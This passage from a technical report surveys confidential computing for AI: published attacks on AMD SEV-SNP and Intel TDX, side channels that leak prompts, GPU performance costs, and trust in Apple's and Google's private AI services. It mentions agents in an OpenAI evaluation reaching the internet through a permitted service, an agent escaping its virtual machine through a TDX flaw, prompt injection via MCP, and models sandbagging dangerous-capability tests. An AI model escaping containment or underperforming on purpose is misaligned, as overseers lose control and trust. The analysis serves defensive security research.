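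The makers stated the exclusion in advance, and it is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company's buildings and staff but not all of its software. But the makers give too little weight to leaked attestation keys. They assume that an attacker has to reach the victim's server, when a key leaked from any genuine server will work unless the customer also checks the server's identity.

### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

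The threat model covers attacks by the host's software, so AMD treats them as flaws to fix. These attacks should worry cloud customers more than interposers do, because a malicious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host can launch them remotely.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker must control | What the researchers obtained | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | The hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Full control of a virtual machine | Microcode in July 2025, platform firmware from June to December 2025 |
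| Fabricked | April 2026 | The hypervisor and the startup firmware | Reading and writing of memory, forged attestation | Firmware in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Autumn 2026 | The hypervisor and the startup firmware | Reading and writing of memory, forged attestation | SEV firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | The hypervisor | Reading of data | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

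The dates are for AMD's server processors, and fixes for some embedded chips come later. AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who then have to issue their own updates, so a fix may take a while to reach a rented machine.

**StackWarp.** Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found a way for the hypervisor to corrupt the stack pointer, which a program uses to keep track of its place. This let them skip password checks and run their own code inside the protected machine (Theobald, *StackWarp*, 2026). They demonstrated attacks on the login program OpenSSH, on sudo (which grants administrator rights) and on RSA encryption keys. The flaw appears only with hyperthreading, in which two streams of instructions share one processor core.

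AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* nonetheless rates the flaw as low severity (3.2 out of 10) on the older of two standard scales and medium on the newer one. These ratings assume a limited loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that takes over the whole virtual machine, so customers should not rely on the score alone.

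CISPA and AMD also disagree about which chips have the flaw. CISPA says every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 is affected, while AMD lists its first two generations of EPYC server chips as unaffected. The disagreement matters little for confidential computing because those EPYC chips predate SEV-SNP, which was introduced with Zen 3.

**Fabricked and Mior.** These attacks target the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors that connects the cores, the memory and other devices. AMD lets the motherboard's startup firmware configure part of this network, although its threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. The security processor is supposed to catch any dangerous settings. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that it missed some. As a result, the table of page owners, which is central to SEV-SNP's access checks, was set up incorrectly, and the hypervisor could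 read and change a guest's memory.

AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and had released firmware for its main server processors by mid-December. It disclosed the flaw the following April in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026). *BreakFAST* (2026), a later attack of the same kind, used the same internal network to make the security processor perform harmful writes. *Mior* (2026) then showed another way to misdirect the security processor's traffic. Before any of these, *RMPocalypse* (2025) had defeated the protection of the same table on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP.

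Repeated attacks on one table suggest a weakness in the design as well as separate bugs. SEV-SNP depends on the security processor to set up this table correctly, but untrusted firmware helps configure the network that the processor uses to do so.

**Skyfall** reads leftover data from the processor's cache. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks and exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates and data from confidential virtual machines. The Hacker News reports that, unlike Mior, Skyfall doesn't let the attacker change a virtual machine's memory or forge attestation.

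Vendors address some attacks with a configuration option instead of a patch. PowerHooK recovers parts of encryption keys from processor power readings available to software on the host. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and points SEV-SNP customers to a supported setting.

Attestation helps customers avoid machines that lack these fixes. For Fabricked and for most chips affected by StackWarp, AMD has published the minimum version numbers that a patched machine should report, and a key service can refuse any machine that reports an older one. A forged report from an unpatched machine should also fail this check, because old firmware cannot sign with a newer version's key. The check does not protect against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

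### Software flaws in TDX

Fewer named attacks have hit TDX, but it has had serious flaws. Google's cloud security team and Intel researchers spent five months in 2025 examining the software module that manages TDX virtual machines, using manual review, custom tools and off-the-shelf AI. SecurityWeek reports that they found five vulnerabilities and another 35 bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements.

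Intel patched all five vulnerabilities. In its February advisory, Intel (2026) rated the flaws as high severity overall and warned that one could let a malicious hypervisor gain extra privileges.

In August, Intel (2026) released updates for further flaws in the module, again rated high. One is more relevant to containing an AI agent than anything in the table of attacks on AMD, because the attacker is privileged software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the host. An agent that had taken over its own operating system would be in that position. Intel says the attack is complex but might allow such software to gain privileges and obtain information.

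Fewer attacks have been published against Intel's TDX than against AMD's SEV-SNP, but this does not show that TDX is safer. AMD has published more documentation and source code, which makes its flaws easier for outsiders to find. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how Intel checks its processors' internal network, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

### Leaks from AI workloads

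Even without reading a language model's memory, an attacker can learn about the text it handles. The pattern of the model's memory accesses depends on that text, and the size and timing of its replies are visible on the network.

#### Prompts and replies

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the best test on current confidential computing hardware. It recovered prompts while the model's program was converting them into tokens. The program looks up each piece of text in a large table, and a malicious host can observe which parts of the table it uses. The attacker must control the hypervisor and know the model's vocabulary, but needs no special equipment or access to the weights. Developers often build their models on public ones with published vocabularies.

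The researchers ran two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights, on an Intel Xeon 6 processor. They tried to recover 500 questions, each of which the model processed only once. Their measure of success was

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

where P is the original prompt, P′ is the recovered text, |P| is the number of characters in P, and d counts the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A perfect copy scores 100%.

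| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from a second test with 500 fictitious personal profiles. While the attack was running, converting a question into tokens took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

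To get these results, the attacker must first complete a preparation stage. For Llama, this took about six hours and thousands of prompts, and the attacker would have to repeat it whenever the model's program restarted. The test machine was also much simpler than a busy AI service, with one virtual processor and no GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that a GPU would not prevent the attack, because the CPU usually converts the text into tokens. That seems right, but they did not test it, and a server handling many prompts at once might produce a trace that is harder to interpret.

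TDXRay worked on all three generations of Xeon processors that Hornetz and colleagues tried. In November 2025, they notified Intel and companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy to customers, stating that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if programmers follow Intel's guidance on side channels.

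Hornetz and colleagues tested such a remedy for the token table, a version whose memory accesses look the same for every piece of text. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds, which is little compared with the time the model needs to answer. The remedy would not protect other parts of the program whose memory accesses depend on the user's text.

Like TDXRay, two other attacks observe activity in the CPU's caches, but they target models that people run on their own machines, outside any TEE. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports an average similarity between recovered and original text of 94.8% for replies and 82.7% for prompts when the attack targeted llama.cpp, a popular program for running models. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues, 2026) recovers replies as the program turns the model's tokens back into text. A TEE that shares its caches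 with the host would not obviously prevent either attack.

Other leaks don't require access to the server. *Can data be stolen from a language model via a side channel?* (Yonatan and Mike, 2025) describes an attack called Whisper Leak, in which two Microsoft researchers inferred whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic from the size and timing of its encrypted packets. An eavesdropper on the network can see the packets' size and timing even if the model runs in a perfect TEE. The attack reveals the topic but not the exact words.

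Another customer of the same service may also learn what a user sent. To save work, many services keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction* describes how a customer could use this timing difference to work out somebody else's prompt. The leak arises inside the service's program, so a TEE around that program doesn't prevent it. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent it, but the service would have to repeat some work.

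#### Weights

There is less evidence that attackers can steal weights through side channels. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. The attacker must be able to see the ciphertext, which TDX and the newest SEV-SNP chips can hide from the host's software. TEE.fail made ciphertext visible again on current Intel and AMD chips, but the researchers used it to extract keys, not weights.

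A thief with an interposer would probably prefer the keys too. Reconstructing billions of weights from patterns in memory would be laborious, and any errors could damage the model. A forged attestation report could cause the owner's key service to release the decryption key for the original file.

#### Links between GPUs

None of these attacks targeted the links between GPUs. The concern about those links comes from their design, mainly that Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Even encrypted links, like those reported for the Vera Rubin racks, might still reveal how much data each GPU sends and when, which is the kind of information Whisper Leak uses from internet traffic.

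### Which boundaries fail

Most of these attacks start from the host or the hardware around it. An agent confined to a virtual machine controls neither, so a broken TEE does not by itself let the agent out. The flaw Intel fixed in August 2026 is an exception. A host that cooperates with the agent would be another, because it could break into the virtual machine that contains the agent's supervisor and take the credentials stored there.

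| Class of attack | Boundary it breaks | What it leaves standing | Shown on current hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer on the memory wires | Between a confidential virtual machine and anyone who can open the server | Protection from people who cannot reach the motherboard, and the GPU's own firewall | Yes, on Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 |
| Leaked attestation key | Between real TEEs and imitations, on any machine | Keys that the owner releases only to approved processors | Yes, on Intel, and used to pass Nvidia's attestation |
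| Host software against SEV-SNP | Between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, until patched | Protection from tenants who do not control the host | Yes, up to Zen 5 |
| Flaws in the TDX module | Between the host and the virtual machine, or between the virtual machine and the module, until patched | The encryption of memory against someone who steals the memory chips | Yes, found by code review and fixed |
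| Cache traces of tokens | Between the host and users' prompts | The weights, and the integrity of the program | Yes, on Xeon 6, with small models on a CPU |
| Size and timing of network traffic | Between an eavesdropper and the topic of a conversation | The exact words, and the weights | Yes, since it does not depend on the server's chip |
| Shared prompt caches | Between customers of one service | The line between the host and the virtual machine | Depends on the service's software, not on the chip |
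| Patterns in encrypted weights | Between the host and the weights | Attestation, and the integrity of the program | Published in 2024, and newer chips can hide the ciphertext from software |
| Tapping of unencrypted NVLink | Between GPUs in one machine and someone who can tap their links | The encrypted path between the CPU and the GPUs | A gap in the H100's design, not a demonstrated theft |

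## What does hardware separation cost at scale?

Running a large language model on GPUs in confidential mode reduces throughput (the number of tokens generated per second) by about 1% to 8% when the serving software suits that mode, and often by 20% to 40% when it doesn't. The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down. The loss comes from commands and data crossing protected boundaries, so it depends on how often a workload crosses them. Operators also face burdens that benchmarks don't measure, such as losing debugging tools and having to approve every software update again.

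### Where the slowdown arises

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran the same matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, with confidential mode on and off. With it on, the GPU reached 99.8% of its ordinary speed. But copying data from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, because all the data has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer.

Slow copying matters little while a model generates text, since only a few kilobytes move between the CPU and GPU per token. But generating a token can require hundreds of commands from the CPU, and each one takes longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential computing raised the time per command to a B200 from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds.

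Confidential mode also makes the CPU wait. Serving software normally prepares the next token while the last one is still being copied back from the GPU. In confidential mode, the program that requests the copy can't continue until it finishes, and the GPU may sit idle in the meantime.

When a large model is split across GPUs, they exchange partial results after every layer. In confidential mode, direct copies between B200s lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption is probably not the only cause. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s, but also 9 to 13 on H200s, which don't encrypt these links. They suspect setup work in Nvidia's closed firmware. Confidential mode on Blackwell also turns off the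 feature that sums the GPUs' partial results in the switches, because the switches are now outside the trusted boundary.

Starting a server takes longer too. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to later requests, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Omega needs about 25 seconds to attest everything from scratch, but loading the weights can take much longer. With the default loader, GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300, although the hardware could move the same data in well under a minute. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. The difference matters to operators that add servers whenever demand rises.

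Some requests cross the boundary more than others. To free GPU memory, a service may move a conversation's intermediate results to the CPU and fetch them back when the user returns. In one test with a small model, this raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. An agent's tool calls also add crossings, which account for Airlock's 7% to 11% overhead.

### Why size and load matter

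Serving software works in steps, each of which produces one more token for every request in the batch. If a step normally takes a time t and confidential mode adds a fixed time c, the share of throughput lost is

x = c / (t + c)

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on one B200 with eight requests at once. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so c was 2.28 milliseconds and the loss was 34%. Each step issued about 185 commands, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each, which accounts for nearly all of the delay. If a step had taken 22 milliseconds without protection, as it might with a larger model or a fuller batch, the same delay would have meant a 9% loss.

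Yin and Wang traced the loss in their own tests to small data copies and ruled out command overhead. They used a different model and GPU, so both explanations may be right. In either case, the loss depends more on the number of crossings than on the amount of data.

Other measurements fit the formula. Verma and Drean report that on a single H200, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost 8% of its throughput, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion lost 1%. On a B300 handling eight requests at once, Gemma 4 31B lost 22% with prompts and replies of 128 tokens each, and 11% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 512.

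Faster GPUs can lose more because they shorten t but not c. The same software and workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

Programmers can reduce c by recording a fixed sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test on a B200, this cut the time for a protected step from 2.41 times the ordinary time to 1.04 times. They can also have a separate thread wait for each token to come back, so that the main program can carry on.

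Once programmers have removed most of c, heavier load can increase the loss for a model split across several GPUs, because more requests mean more traffic over the encrypted links. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, had no measurable loss on eight B200s with up to eight requests at once, but lost 5.4% with 64 or more. Reply length mattered even more. With 32 requests at once, the loss was 14% for replies of 256 tokens and 1% for replies of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires a large exchange between the GPUs, and a long reply spreads that overhead over more tokens.

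### Measured losses

*Confidential LLM Inference*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares CPU and GPU TEEs on the same model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. On one H100, the performance loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. On a single Intel processor, TDX reduced performance by 5.5% to 10.7% and SGX by 4.8% to 6.2%, compared with running directly on the hardware. Part of TDX's loss comes from using a virtual machine, which reduced performance by 1.8% to 5.4% even without protection.

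When the work was spread over two processors, the overhead of CPU TEEs rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX, mainly because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. With one request at a time, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX, but the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128. Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding for this study.

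The table below adds results from newer GPUs and larger models. vLLM and SGLang are widely used serving programs, and "patched" means programmers have adapted the software to confidential mode.

| Model and hardware | Software | Requests at once | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one B200 | SGLang | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Patched SGLang | 1 to 32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
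| Qwen3.6-27B, one B300 | vLLM | 128 | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one B300 | vLLM with one setting changed | 128 | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Patched SGLang | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched SGLang | 32 | 2.8% to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM | 1 | 54% | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM | 128 | 32% | Verma and Drean |
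| Qwen3.5-397B, B300 server | Patched SGLang | 4 to 256 | 1% to 7.5% | Nvidia |

All the Blackwell figures come from Nvidia or from companies that work on confidential computing: Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean). They have a commercial interest in reporting low figures, but Phala and Tinfoil also published many high ones. Most of their results come from single runs, while Confidential.ai repeated its main MiniMax measurements five times in each mode.

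The median performance loss across the 14 configurations in Nvidia's own table was 3.5%, and only two configurations met the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia advertises. The median loss is still a good result for a model of this size.

Confidential.ai's patched single-GPU run used a model nine times larger than the unpatched run, which would have reduced the loss anyway, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the patches. The patches do seem to work, since in a separate single-GPU timing they cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. Even with the patches, the 72-billion-weight model lost up to 6.5% in a test with different prompt and reply lengths.

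A low figure can also mean that the GPU was lightly loaded. GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% on a B300, but that test limited the load to about 1.2 requests per second. The GPU had idle time, so the delays hardly affected its throughput.

For Vera Rubin, whose boundary covers a whole rack, Nvidia describes performance as "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no figures with the claim. Results from eight GPUs may not carry over to 72, since a model split across more GPUs sends more traffic between them.

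Training generally loses more performance than well-tuned inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10% to 13% on eight B200s at a common numerical precision, and Verma and Drean measured losses of 18% to 32% when fine-tuning existing models on H200s and B300s.

### From one server to a fleet

If protection removes a share x of throughput, a service that used to need N GPUs now needs

N / (1 − x)

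For a service that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection, the measured losses translate roughly as follows:

| Throughput lost | A similar measured case | GPUs needed | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s | 1,020 | 20 |
| 7% | Nvidia's worst result for Qwen3.5-397B | 1,075 | 75 |
| 20% | Qwen3.6-27B on unmodified vLLM | 1,250 | 250 |
| 35% | Qwen3-8B on unpatched SGLang | 1,540 | 540 |

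*Confidential LLM Inference* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so 250 extra GPUs would cost $7.5 million. An operator could pay for a lot of software work with that money. In Yin and Wang's test of Qwen3.6-27B, changing one setting cut the loss from 21% to 9%, which would save about 170 of the extra GPUs.

The formula assumes throughput determines the size of the fleet. A service that promises fast replies may need more GPUs than the formula predicts, because it has to keep its batches small, and small batches lose the most. A service with idle GPUs at its busiest hour may not need any extra.

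How an operator divides a model among GPUs can affect performance more than protection does. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four B200s at 94% of the speed it reached on eight. Two groups of four would therefore serve nearly twice as many users as one group of eight, and encryption would slow them less.

Energy follows the same pattern. Confidential mode doesn't increase GPU energy use per hour, because a GPU draws less power while it waits, but it can increase energy use per token. Asad and Grunseid conclude that energy use doesn't rise, but in their unpatched test with 64 requests, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took 29% more GPU energy. In a test that lost only 2% of throughput, energy per token hardly changed.

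These overheads are tiny compared with those of computing on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate without ever decrypting its inputs, and secure multi-party computation splits the work so that no single party sees all the data. Forough and colleagues give a slowdown of 100 to 10,000 times for both, so a job that needs 1,000 GPUs would need at least 100,000 to finish in the same time. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that homomorphic encryption can take minutes to classify a simple image and doesn't by itself reveal whether the server tampered with the calculation. Its great advantage is that the data stay encrypted even if the chip has a flaw or someone taps its memory. For now, it is an option for small calculations on very sensitive data.

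### What the benchmarks leave out

**Debugging.** Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode because precise timings could leak secrets. Engineers can still profile the CPU's side and measure overall speed, but they can't easily see which GPU operation is slow. The restriction also gives self-tuning software bad data, because one standard timing function can return negative values. Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU to debug mode to trace individual commands, which would make a production system fail attestation.

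**Networking between servers.** GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network adapters, but confidential mode blocks this on the B200 servers that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data have to go through the CPUs. For H100s in the cloud, *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. The slowdown affects models too large for one server and services that read prompts on one server and generate replies on another. The benchmarks above all ran on single servers, so their results don't include this slowdown.

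**Patching.** Every update to the attested software changes its measurement, so the operator has to add the new value to the key service's list before installing the update. During a gradual rollout, the service has to accept both versions. Urgent security fixes have to go through the same procedure.

The software under the workload also has to meet specific requirements. For Protected PCIe on eight Hopper GPUs, Nvidia lists minimum driver and firmware versions and supports only a few operating systems. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) says that managing TEEs doesn't fit easily into Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their containers. Red Hat offers software to automate the work, and Spectro Cloud sells a product that keeps GPU servers in the state required to pass attestation. Operators who buy such help take on another supplier and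 another expense.

**Outages.** Servers that are already running should keep working through a short failure of the attestation or key service, but servers that are starting up may not get their keys. The worst time for this would be after a power cut, when a whole data centre restarts at once. An operator that wants to avoid this needs backup services, which it must guard as carefully as the originals because they can also release the weights.

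The fleet formula applies only to GPUs with a confidential mode. The A100, still useful for smaller models, has none, so an operator that wants to protect everything has to replace its A100s or keep them for work that isn't sensitive. For a company with many older chips, replacing them could easily cost more than a 7% loss of throughput. On-chip governance mechanisms would again require new or modified hardware.

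**Physical security.** Confidential computing doesn't let an operator save money on guards, because cheap interposers can defeat the CPU's protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that a fleet spread over many countries is only as secure as its least secure chip and data centre. If the key service releases the weights to every approved site, a thief can choose the one with the weakest locks or the most easily bribed technician. The operator can either bring every site up to the same standard or keep its most valuable models at a few well-guarded ones and accept slower replies and less spare capacity elsewhere.

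## What must still be trusted when the hardware works?

Even when every hardware boundary holds, people have to trust the rules for what an agent may do, the companies that make and certify the chips, and whoever approves the software that runs on them. A working boundary also hides what happens behind it, which protects users' data and the model's weights but can conceal misuse from an operator or a regulator.

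### Permitted actions

An operator can use hardware to limit where an agent's requests go, but not to check whether they are wise. An agent allowed to email customers can quote them the wrong price, and one allowed to edit a company's code can add a security flaw while fixing a bug. Omega or Airlock would let that edit through if the policy permitted it.

An approved connection can also give an agent more access than the operator intended, because the agent may be able to use whatever the service at the other end can reach. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation reached the internet through an internal software-download service they had permission to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Operators therefore have to examine each permitted service as carefully as the boundary.

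Attestation can confirm that a tool runs the expected software, but Forough and colleagues stress that a genuine tool may still return harmful instructions. A model poisoned during training also passes attestation. MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, makes deception easier because a tool's server can insert messages that look as if the user wrote them. Forough and colleagues cite a test of 847 attack scenarios in which MCP raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23% to 41% over comparable connections without it.

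Permission gets vaguer when agents pass work to each other. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for under 200 euros. The agent hands the job to a booking agent, which asks a payment agent to pay. All three may run approved software in TEEs, but the price limit exists only as text passed between them, and any of them can drop or misread it. Forough and colleagues note that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised. A fixed limit on the payment tool would solve the problem here, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and an instruction such as "choose somewhere quiet" can't be expressed as a number.

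### Signing keys and closed firmware

Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone with access to a chip maker's certifying keys could produce a valid report for any software, without having the chip that supposedly ran it. The TEE.fail attack did something similar with one machine's key. Misuse of a maker's root key would be worse, because the key could certify any number of machines that don't exist, and revoking it would invalidate the genuine ones too.

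Gloria Z considers the closed firmware and factories behind these chips the biggest obstacle to using TEEs to verify AI agreements. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra partly address this, and some open designs are used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. The dispute over backdoors in AI chips is hard to settle partly for the same reason.

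One way to depend less on a single maker is to repeat the work on several makers' TEEs and accept the result only if all the reports agree. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, warn that this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs can leak the data. Suppose each of k TEEs fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(false result) = p^k

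P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p were 5%, going from one TEE to two would cut the chance of a false result from 5% to 0.25%, but raise the chance of a leak from 5% to almost 10%. A regulator might accept that trade to get a reliable test result, but a developer guarding its weights probably wouldn't.

Someone also has to decide which software to approve. If a company approves a version of its service that copies users' prompts, the hardware will run that version and attest to it correctly. Apple and Google have both built AI services on protected hardware, but the services differ in how well outsiders can check this decision.

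### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a user's device decides which servers to trust with requests that need a larger model than the device can run:

1. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public log. It can add entries, but it can't remove one without detection.
2. The device asks for servers. A load balancer suggests a few without learning who the user is.
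3. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address.
5. The server answers the request and deletes it. Apple's staff can't log in to the server remotely, and only preset types of log entries and statistics can leave it.

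To run a modified version of the software for one person, Apple would have to put that version's measurement in the public log. Researchers can download the software images, compare them with the log, and run a slightly adapted copy on a Mac.

However, outsiders can't check everything. Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release before it publishes the image, so a harmful release could process requests before anyone outside had examined it, although the log would preserve the evidence. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so anyone looking for a hidden function in the rest has to read machine code.

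Outsiders also can't confirm that the chips contain nothing extra. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre, but users have to trust the result. The device's own check is Apple software, so users also rely on Apple not to remove it in an update.

In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a safeguard against dishonest or compromised chip makers. Software attestation for any component that could leak user data must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so no single vendor could forge the evidence. The data must still pass through both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, so a hidden flaw in either could expose them.

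Unlike most users of confidential computing, Apple keeps the host's software in the trusted computing base and opens it to inspection, because it doesn't want to rely on TDX alone to stop side channels and other attacks from the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google built this host software as open source. At the June announcement, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

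### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists uses on Pixel phones such as summaries of recordings and Magic Cue, which makes timely suggestions. The servers that handle requests use AMD's SEV-SNP, and the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

A Pixel phone relies on Google to check Google's own servers, and doesn't compare the server's measurement with a public log. The phone encrypts its request with a public key included in its software, and an internal Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses that key only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

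Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that the service protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, Google could make Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that sends copies of the data elsewhere.

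As Anderson and colleagues note, Google cannot avoid having this power because it designs the chips that process the unencrypted data. It could, however, make any use of the power easier for outsiders to detect. Apple also designs its own server chips, but its devices reject software that is missing from the public log.

Google publishes a hash of each program before it handles requests. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls this a first step and says the next is to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Only someone who has the program can compare it with the hash. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it allowed into its internal systems could verify what was running.

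Even invited auditors had to take some things on trust. The review excluded the AMD platform. The auditors checked that a crash would not save users' data to a file by watching on a shared screen while Google deliberately crashed three programs. They also reviewed more than 370 permitted connections to other Google services. Those permissions help prevent accidental leaks, but a malicious program could ignore them.

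| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| What the company publishes | Measurements, software images and some source code | Hashes of the programs |
| Who can examine the server software | Any researcher | Google and auditors it admits |
| Who approves new versions | Apple | Google |

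### When secrecy protects the wrong party

Someone could rent a confidential virtual machine and use it to run a stolen model or a fraud scheme, and the cloud company would see little more than network traffic and processor use. Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes users' requests after answering them, which protects their privacy. But if Apple learned of a new kind of abuse, it could not search old requests to find out how long the abuse had been going on.

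Gloria Z replies that privacy and oversight can coexist if the safeguards run inside the sealed environment. The attested program would contain the safety filter, the access rules and a log of how much computing it used. An auditor would check the program and its attestation without needing to read users' conversations. Such a service could be easier to audit than an ordinary one, whose users usually have no evidence of what software it runs. Google's service already does some of this, since a sealed server checks each reply against Google's policies before the user receives it.

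An early prototype applied the idea to leasing a model to a borrower the owner doesn't trust. The borrower runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights, while the owner receives reliable usage figures and can switch the model off. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, built the prototype with the start-up Mithril Security and described it in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). The prototype ran on Intel CPUs with SGX, and its makers acknowledged that it was slow and needed defences against some hardware attacks.

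#### Testing a hidden model

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions. Both sides check the TEE's attestation, then encrypt and upload their files. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. When the model later serves users, another TEE checks that its weights match the audited ones, and each user can get signed evidence linking the reply they received to the score.

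The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on a CPU in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the TEE, compared with $2.61 on a CPU without it and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE roughly doubled the cost, while using a CPU instead of a GPU multiplied it by about 22, so confidential GPUs should close much of the gap.

Memory limits forced the researchers to compress the model's weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU, though other differences in the setup explain part of the gap. Their design lets a developer offer the compressed model's score as evidence about the full model, but a regulator should treat that score as an approximation. A regulator also can't tell from an attested score whether a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous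 abilities.

#### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for attesting that an agent's replies went through a particular open-source safety filter, without revealing the agent's own instructions. The system detected every simulated attempt to change the filter, the signed evidence or the reply. Filtering and replying were 25% to 38% slower inside the TEE, and creating the evidence took another tenth of a second.

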